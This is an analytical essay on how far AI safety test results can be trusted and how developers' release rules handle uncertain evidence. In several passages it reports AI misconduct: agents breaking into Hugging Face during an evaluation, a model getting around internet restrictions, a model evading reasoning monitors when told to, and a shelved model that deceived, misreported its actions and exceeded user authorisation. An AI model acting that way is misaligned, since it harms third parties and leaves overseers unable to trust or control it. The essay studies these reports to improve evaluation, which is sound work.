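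Measured detection rates for AI models are often well below 80%. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent, without special tools, identified the planted behaviour in only about 37% of audits. It reliably noticed flattery in ordinary conversation, but often did not encounter behaviours that appear only in particular contexts. With a 37% detection rate in the invented case, a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to 3.6%. The true effect could be larger or smaller, partly because AuditBench gives no false alarm rate.

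We can include the doubt about natural flaws in the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that natural flaws resemble the planted ones, in which case the method catches 80% of them. If they don't, it flags flawed and sound models equally often, 10% of the time. The average detection rate is then 45%, and a clean result leaves a 3.1% chance of a flaw. Even if the method had found every planted flaw in a very large study, a clean result would still leave a 2.6% chance. Testing the method on more planted flaws of the same kind would therefore help much less than evidence about whether natural flaws resemble them.

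A detection rate also stops applying once a developer trains a model to pass the test. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, supposes that only 10% of newly trained models have the intended goals, and that a test passes 90% of these and fails 90% of the others. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with a new training method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of having the intended goals. If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the post predicts that the chance would stay near 10%, because training would mostly teach models with other goals to pass. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the prediction of 10% is a judgement about how training works. Anyone reading that a model passed a test should therefore ask whether the developer used that test, or something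 similar, in training.

### What do 300 trials without a failure show?

Many safety tests count failures over a large number of trials. If a model fails at a true rate r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%, so after 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n.

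Supporting a lower limit on the failure rate takes many more trials. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure are enough for a limit of 10%, but that 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A model that failed once in 10,000 requests would complete a suite of that size without a failure about 81% of the time. This matters far more for rare, catastrophic harms than for common, minor ones.

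The limit also holds only for situations like those the testers sampled. Three hundred clean trials with single messages in English put no limit on the failure rate in Welsh or in long conversations. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that requests within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of those users were not attackers, so the sets could still resemble real attacks, but a developer needs some evidence of that resemblance to apply a clean result to attackers.

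Trials may not be independent either. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 basic requests, each written in ten ways, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes for different versions of the same request. By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, they provide about as much information as 158 independent requests, which raises the limit from 1% to about 1.9%. If an expert makes a hundred attempts to break a model, adapting each to the last, the attempts are only one trial by Kaur's definition, because repeating the trial would mean starting the whole campaign again.

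The choice of what to count can greatly change the upper limit on an error rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an evaluation method made no false acceptances among 20 independent components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on its false acceptance rate. Counting the same results in 54 finer units would have lowered the limit to 5.4%, but the paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

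Developers' reports of zeros are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used in the formula directly. A published "0%" without the number of trials is even less useful, since it may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

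### When do several weak tests help?

Suppose that several tests each catch 60% of flaws and have a 10% false alarm rate. One clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2.3%. If the tests err independently, a second clean result lowers it to about 1.0% and a third to 0.5%, slightly better than the single test with a 90% detection rate. But each added test also raises the chance of a false alarm, so a sound model would have only a 73% chance of passing all three.

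If the second test only repeats the first, its clean result adds no information, and the chance stays at 2.3%. In the study of medical prediction models, the language model audited each of the 24 models three times, and the three audits always agreed. Because the repeats added no information, the study counted its 72 audits as 24, which gave an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Treating all 72 as independent would have wrongly raised the lower end to about 88%.

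Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. Suppose that neither test can detect 30% of flaws, and that each independently catches six in seven of the rest. Each test then catches 60% of all flaws, but a second clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 2.3% to 2.0%. A model could pass several tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic sees this as a possible weakness of behavioural evaluations.

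When nobody knows how much mistakes overlap, Srivastava recommends using the worst case. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail, but the true figure could be as high as 10%. For tests, the equivalent is to assume that a second clean result adds nothing until there is evidence that it does. Planted flaws can provide some of that evidence. If each test misses 40% of them, independent tests would both miss about 16%, while tests with identical blind spots would both miss 40%. A test of behaviour and an inspection of the training data seem more likely to have different blind spots than two sets of similar questions, but measuring the overlap would be better than assuming this.

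### Why is success usually stronger evidence than failure?

A model that completes a task in a capability test has shown that it can do the task, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test brings the ability out in half of the models that have it, and 2% of models without it also pass. A pass raises the chance to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 11%. To make a failure more informative, testers have to improve elicitation and measure how well it works. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a positive control, which is a model already known to have the ability, and writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them.

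A pass is strong evidence of an ability only if models without it rarely pass. Such models may pass because the answers were in their training data, the grader is lenient or the scoring has a loophole. If 30% of models without the ability passed, a pass would raise the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to only 29%. Testers can often check these explanations by reading the model's work, repeating the task in a new form and having a person regrade the result. A genuine pass can still mislead if the test is much easier than the dangerous task, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested.

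The Redwood Research essay warns that a sufficiently hard search for bad behaviour will probably make any model misbehave, so finding misbehaviour would not show that the model was scheming. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the search succeeds on unsafe models than on safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, one failed attempt with a method that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is stronger evidence of safety than five failed attempts with a method that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

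A single failure on a large safety test can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. Kaur considers a test of 520 requests and asks whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times, so one failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, and no failures favour it by about 14 to 1. Kaur says a clean result outweighs a single failure in this case, but both results favour the lower rate. For rarer harms, a single failure favours the higher rate and is more informative than no failures. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, while no failures favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

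### Is this false precision?

One objection to these calculations is that they make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has measured a 5% prior for a serious flaw, and a developer could choose inputs that give the answer it wants. "A 0.6% chance of a flaw" also sounds more scientific than "probably fine", even when both come from the same hunch.

But a developer who concludes from a clean audit that its model is probably fine has already made an assumption about the detection rate. The calculation makes that assumption explicit and shows how much the conclusion depends on it. In the invented example, a false alarm rate of 30% instead of 10% would raise the chance of a flaw after a clean result from 0.6% to 0.7%. A detection rate of 30% instead of 90% would raise it to 3.9%. Two people who disagree about the model should therefore focus on the detection rate. Barnett and Thiergart want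 regulators to require a similar exercise in words, in which developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and outside experts review them.

An assessor doesn't need to know the exact inputs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method in which an assessor states only partial beliefs and then finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. Suppose an assessor believes only that the prior probability of a flaw is between 2% and 10% and that the detection rate is between 40% and 90%, with a false alarm rate of 10%. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is between 0.2% and 6.9%. Anyone who accepts those ranges can conclude that the chance is below 7%, but not that it is below 1%.

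The objection is much stronger when a number appears without its inputs. If the summary of a system card gives the "0.6%" but omits the assumed 90% detection rate, readers will be more confident than they should be. A developer should publish the 0.6% figure only if it also publishes the assumed detection rate alongside it.

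## How do unvalidated results affect decisions to release a model?

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even when it does not know how dangerous the model is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for this decision. Under all three, a company that finds signs of a dangerous ability adds safeguards and then has to satisfy itself that they are good enough.

### What triggers safeguards, and who clears a model?

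OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends which safeguards to use.

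OpenAI has since added more steps. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

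For each of its thresholds, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to apply and stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks, and security against model theft. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For big advances in capability, the company's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that appoints board members) each have a veto, according to thezvi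 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it uses early-warning evaluations and applies some protections before a model reaches one of these levels. An internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before a model's broad release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the outside policy tracker ConductAtlas. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

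The same criticism applies to the other two companies, because "sufficiently minimized" and "a strong argument" don't specify how much doubt is acceptable. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. When the evidence is unclear, each company's leaders decide whether it is good enough.

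### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

Precautionary classification means giving a model the protections meant for a dangerous capability because the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its models had been getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons, but Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time allowed weaker protections only if it could rule this out. It had done so for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3. Filters strict enough to stop an attacker will also block some legitimate scientists, which is why there are exemptions for trusted users.

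In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, the company had set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls as its models approached the High level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Preparing early lets a developer take precautions without delaying a launch to build safeguards. The remaining burden falls mostly on users whose harmless biology questions the safeguards block.

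The laboratory trial with novices is a rough check on both decisions because it used models of the same generation. It found no clear benefit from AI help but could not rule out a large one. The trial therefore did not settle whether the safeguards were necessary, and nobody could have known this when the decisions were made.

OpenAI gave its first "High" rating in cybersecurity to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, again describing the rating as a precaution. The commentary on the Preparedness Framework had called the threshold for High in cybersecurity vague and pointed out that it required a model to automate attacks, although a model might greatly help human hackers before it could do that. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse and piloted a programme of trusted access for security work. It also offered $10 million in API credits, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI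 Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

Blockchain News described the rating as a milestone the model had achieved. A reader could easily take "High" as a finding about the model, when it partly reflected what OpenAI could not establish. A developer can reduce this confusion by stating with each rating whether it has evidence that the model crossed the threshold and whether it has evidence that the model did not.

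### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to a finding

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days, which it called preliminary.

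Without waiting for better evidence, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for risky actions.

By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra greatly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, which the company had collected because it doubted the perfect score on ExploitBench. During that evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

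These results are easier to check than most evidence about dangerous capabilities, because an attack either works or fails, and the people who maintain the software can confirm the flaw. They don't fully meet the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. But a model that can successfully attack two hardened targets is probably dangerous enough to need the safeguards, so this mismatch would rarely change the decision to add them.

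The precaution was disruptive this time, though its effects are hard to separate from those of an incident in July. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the doubts about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and did not restart its largest frontier run until 28 August. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored.

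The release decision also had drawbacks for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had weaker evidence for this judgement than for Astra being dangerous. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. On one honeypot test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did, but OpenAI later urged caution about clean honeypot results, which applies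 to this one too.

Another safeguard had also become less dependable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. That comparison is reassuring about how Astra tends to behave, but it comes from the kind of propensity test whose clean results are hardest to interpret.

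### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that poor results stopped

By contrast, test results led OpenAI to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company announced the decision on 28 September. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

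The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up on hard tasks. A model that persists longer at a task might also be more likely to exceed its instructions, but the press accounts don't say whether OpenAI investigated this possible link. OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

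These accounts give neither the scores nor the required threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. This matters less for a decision not to release a model than for a decision to release one. If a model misreports its actions in a test, OpenAI has seen the behaviour and can read the record. If the model had behaved well, OpenAI would have needed a further argument that it would also do so outside the tests. The tests may still have been so contrived that the misreporting would be rare in ordinary use, in which case OpenAI gave up a launch for little benefit.

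Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and customers have their own reasons to avoid an agent that oversteps its instructions. OpenAI had also halted training of its strongest models after one of them got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, and Anthropic released a new model on the same day. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The case shows that poor results on a company's own tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the company had no other strong model to sell.

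### Did weak tests become a reason for weaker promises?

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the fixed AI Safety Levels with a requirement to make a strong case for safety through analysis and arguments. It also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what the company thought every developer should do. Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments.

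Anthropic gives two separate reasons, one about measurement and one about competition. First, it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. Its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Second, if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

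thezvi objects to both. He cites another critic, aysja, who argued that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. He adds that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself when the stakes are high enough. In his view the most important omission is a gate that a model must pass before release. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to preserve its practical ability to pause.

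The charge about measurement has some merit, because uncertainty is not in itself a reason for flexibility. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied stronger protections under its rules. It could have kept the same rule for every later threshold and assumed that a model had crossed it whenever the tests were ambiguous.

But that rule would have become much harder to follow. ASL-3 protections were ready in time for Opus 4. For more advanced capabilities, Anthropic now recommends security against attackers as capable as states, roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. A developer that could neither rule out the capability nor build such security would have had to stop. The weakness of the tests therefore explains why Anthropic wanted arguments instead of fixed levels, but not why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.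 Only the argument about competition could justify dropping the promise, and that argument would apply just as well if the tests were perfect.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to thezvi, Karnofsky thinks the new version keeps the policy's original purposes, which include pushing the company to reduce risks and trying out practices that others could adopt.

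Some evidence now modestly supports Karnofsky's view that softer goals can push Anthropic. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of January 2027 and was only moderately confident of meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and no release depended on it.

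Anthropic also postponed the early training of its next model in November, by at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards, although no fixed threshold required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A promise to pause would matter most when the company's leaders did not want to pause, which was not the case in either of these examples.

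### Which mistake is worse?

A developer can add safeguards to a model that did not need them, or release a dangerous model without them. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the harm it would then do without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards, including delay and blocked legitimate work. If the safeguards prevent a fraction e of the harm, they are worth adding when

p > C / (e × L)

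For example, suppose a dangerous model would cause $5 billion of expected harm, and safeguards that cost $50 million would prevent nearly all of it. The safeguards are worth adding if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. If they would prevent only half the harm, p has to be above 2%. These dollar figures are invented, and nobody can put a reliable price on a pandemic. But the larger the possible harm is relative to the cost of safeguards, the less evidence of danger a developer needs to justify adding them.

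A weak test can provide that much evidence. With the test from the previous section, which flags 30% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, an alarm triples the odds of danger, while a clean result lowers them by only 22%. Suppose a developer uses safeguards when it estimates the probability of danger to be above 1%. An alarm would lead it to add safeguards if its starting estimate was between about 0.34% and 1%. A clean result would lead it to drop them only if it started between 1% and about 1.3%. A developer that started at 5% should keep the safeguards whatever the result.

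Some weak tests are instead more informative when they find nothing. If a test flagged 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, an alarm would be weak evidence of danger, but a clean result would lower the odds of danger eightfold and could reasonably help to clear a model. The developer would first have to know that the test misses only 5% of dangerous models. Nobody knows the miss rate of an unvalidated test, so a developer can use one to raise an alarm but should not use it to clear a model.

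A false alarm also does less harm than false reassurance because a developer can respond to an alarm in stages. OpenAI first responded to the doubts about Astra by restricting and monitoring the model while it gathered more evidence, and it could have lifted those restrictions if better tests had been reassuring. Releasing a model is harder to undo. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't reverse the harm already done, and nobody can recall a model whose weights have been stolen.

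This argument has limits, because needless safeguards can cause harm as well as lose money. Cyber safeguards block some defenders who would have found and fixed flaws, which can leave other systems more exposed. Anthropic's argument about competition also adds to C, because a delay creates danger if it gives the lead to a less careful company. These harms are real but easy to exaggerate, and a developer has an obvious interest in exaggerating them. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer that relies on the competition argument should at least say which competitor would gain, how much time it would gain, and why its model would be more dangerous.

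### What happens when every model sets off the alarm?

If every model crosses a safety threshold, the threshold no longer helps anyone identify which models are dangerous, and several thresholds are close to that point. Anthropic treated both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, and thezvi expects essentially all of Anthropic's future models to need ASL-3 protections. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, had crossed various thresholds, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. In November, OpenAI gave its second Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws.

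This is not a serious problem for cheap safeguards, because a developer can apply them to every model and use its testing time for something else. The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, so tests of the safeguards need the validation effort that previously went into tests of capability. OpenAI's use of its "Critical" rating has moved in this direction. It released both of its Critical models within nine weeks, and the rating mainly affected who could use which abilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group of vetted customers.

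A company cannot adopt expensive safeguards, such as stopping training for weeks or building security against state attackers, every time a weak test gives a worrying result. If its rules require this, its staff will come under pressure to explain the results away. The company needs a second, more accurate test for the models that the first one flags, as doctors follow a cheap screening test with a biopsy. OpenAI did something similar for Astra, following preliminary evaluations with tests on newer vulnerabilities and expert testing.

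A developer may instead change the threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a threshold for cyber operations, and thezvi suspects that this is because Anthropic's models would have passed every test. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the framework's highest levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By contrast, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in April, in some domains, alongside its Critical Capability Levels. Replacing a threshold that every model crosses can be sensible, since the threshold no longer helps anyone decide whether to release a model. But a company that does this just as a model reaches the threshold should say which protections the old rule would have required and whether it will still apply them.

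## How can results be sorted by how far they are trusted, and how does a test earn more trust?

A developer may have dozens of test results, some well supported and others barely checked. Under current release rules, its leaders mostly decide case by case how much weight to give each one. They could instead decide in advance which decisions each test may influence, and add to that list as evidence for the test grows. Government statisticians, drug regulators and forensic scientists already do roughly this.

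### Official statistics in development

British government statisticians sometimes publish figures before they have finished testing the method behind them. They label these figures "official statistics in development" (called "experimental statistics" until September 2023). Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023), the label is temporary. Each release must begin by describing the methods and their quality, and the producer must publish a plan for the remaining development. Readers may use the figures but should expect a wider margin of uncertainty.

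Even for figures with this label, the Office for Statistics Regulation requires producers to be satisfied that a figure is a meaningful estimate of its subject. If it is not, they should publish the work as research on methods, or stop. At the end of the development period, the producer drops the label, stops publishing, or continues the development. The Government Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* (2019) lists what to consider, including whether the methods have held up in the circumstances that matter to users and whether coverage is good enough. The regulator has no formal role in this decision. It does have one in accreditation, a higher status than ordinary official statistics, for which it assesses the figures against a code of practice. A producer cannot remove accreditation without the regulator's approval.

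Figures can also lose their status. The Labour Force Survey is the main household survey behind UK employment figures. In November 2023 the regulator removed the accreditation of its estimates after response rates fell (Office for Statistics Regulation, *State of the Statistical System 2026*, 2026). The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, brought back face-to-face interviews and raised the incentives for taking part. In August 2026 two ONS directors wrote that response levels were again similar to those before the pandemic, so ONS would drop the "in development" label (McKeown and Woolford, *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, 2026). They added that ONS would not ask for the accreditation back because its priority was a replacement survey.

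The regulator then changed the accreditation from suspended to cancelled. In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, the head of the regulator listed 20 affected sets of statistics from eight public bodies. He left out regional figures on household income because the survey data were only one input and did not determine the result. The same distinction would be useful for AI. When a test turns out to be unreliable, a developer should reopen the conclusions that depend mainly on it but can keep those with enough other support.

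### Biomarkers qualified for one use

A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body, such as blood pressure or the level of a protein in the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can "qualify" a biomarker, which lets any drug developer rely on it for one stated purpose, called the context of use. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the context of use names the type of biomarker and the decision it will inform. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists common ways that applicants ask for too much, including proposing a context that covers many diseases at once or putting more than one context in an application.

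Applicants need two kinds of evidence to qualify a biomarker. Analytical validation establishes that the laboratory test measures the biomarker accurately and reproducibly. Clinical validation establishes that the biomarker is related to an outcome that matters, such as how long patients survive. Many of AI evaluators' checks, such as rerunning a test or comparing graders, correspond to analytical validation and provide little evidence about whether the score predicts harm.

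The FDA sets no numerical standard for the strength of this relationship. The evidence it expects depends on what would happen if the biomarker were wrong. If a safety biomarker misses early signs of poisoning, people in a trial could be injured, and if it raises false alarms, developers could abandon a good drug. If the applicant also uses existing safety checks, a mistake does less damage, and the FDA may accept weaker evidence.

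Applicants can also start with a narrow use, which helps produce the data for a wider one. For example, the FDA might first qualify a biomarker for choosing doses and later, with more data, for measuring whether a drug works.

The FDA decides whether to qualify a biomarker after the applicant submits a letter of intent, a plan and a full package of evidence. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a committee that includes senior leaders of the agency's drug centre makes the final decision. Qualification is voluntary, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that companies may use an unqualified biomarker if the FDA division reviewing their drug agrees.

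### A sound method and a competent examiner

A fingerprint examiner can perfectly follow a procedure that is poor at telling people apart. In a 2016 report on forensic methods, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology therefore distinguished "foundational validity", the soundness of a method, from "validity as applied", its correct use in a particular case. To establish foundational validity for a method that relies on human judgement, researchers give examiners samples whose source the researchers know and measure how often the examiners are wrong. To establish validity as applied, an examiner must show that they can apply the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. The council could only advise, and American judges decide whether a jury hears the evidence.

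*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI. An evaluator may be able to apply a method properly even if the method cannot support the claim. Licensing or certifying evaluators would therefore not validate their tests.

### A proposal for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues discuss independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. They propose that a standards body separate the criteria that evaluators can already check from those that lack a reliable measure. Whether a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests might belong to the first group, and whether it has a hidden goal to the second. Duties would begin with what evaluators can check now and expand as methods develop. If an evaluator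 were asked a question for which no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists, it would have to disclose that.

Under the proposal, evaluators would also be licensed in stages. At first, a licence would depend on technical expertise, knowledge of the field and documented quality management. Once validated methods exist, a licence would also require using them. Research institutions would run validation studies, evaluators would justify their choice of method for each question, and an oversight body would check the justification. Most of these institutions do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work.

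The duty to disclose is probably the most useful part, since neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the American state laws discussed earlier explicitly require it. The phasing is riskier, because Kalkar and colleagues do not specify how good a method must be before a duty begins, or set a deadline for developing one. If no duty began until a reliable measure existed, developers would have the fewest duties for the risks that are hardest to measure. A regulator could avoid this by requiring safeguards from the start and phasing in only the duty to pass a test.

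California's new law on these organisations, SB 813, requires much less. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, has the final text (*SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must decide how evaluators can apply for official designation. Applicants must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, and designated evaluators must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods. No clause requires evaluators to show that a method measures what they claim.

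The agency could still add such a requirement, because it writes the detailed criteria and must consider existing standards and best practices when it does. Developers do not have to hire a designated evaluator. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might therefore benefit in court from an audit that relied on unvalidated tests.

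### An illustrative scheme with three tiers

The scheme below is only an illustration, assembled from features of these precedents. It sorts tests by what people may do with the results.

| Tier | Permitted use of a result | Evidence the test needs | Who places it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Publish it, discuss it, order more tests | A clear statement of what the test should measure | The developer |
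| Alarm | Also add or keep safeguards, or delay a release | Repeatable results, a checked grader, and more alarms for flawed models than for sound ones | The developer, which publishes its evidence |
| Clearance | Also count a clean result as one reason to release a model or relax a safeguard, for one stated use | Prediction of an outcome outside the test, and independent replication | An outside body |

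The clearance tier requires more evidence because false reassurance usually does more harm than a false alarm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express the general principle as a rule for any decision D, given evidence E:

take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here Conf(D | E) is the confidence that the evidence justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold that depends on the stakes and on which mistake would be worse. They don't prescribe values for the threshold but insist that an organisation set it in advance. The tiers are a rough version of this, with a low threshold for adding a safeguard and a high one for removing it.

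### Taking one test through the tiers

Suppose a developer builds Overreach, a test of whether an AI agent goes beyond what its user has allowed. The agent gets 200 office and programming tasks, each with an easy way to overstep, such as a password it finds but has no permission to use. The test raises an alarm if the agent oversteps in at least 5% of the tasks. The test and all the results below are invented.

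The information tier is the first in which a developer might rely too heavily on test results. The developer may use the scores to decide what to investigate, but may not cite a low score as a reason to release a model.

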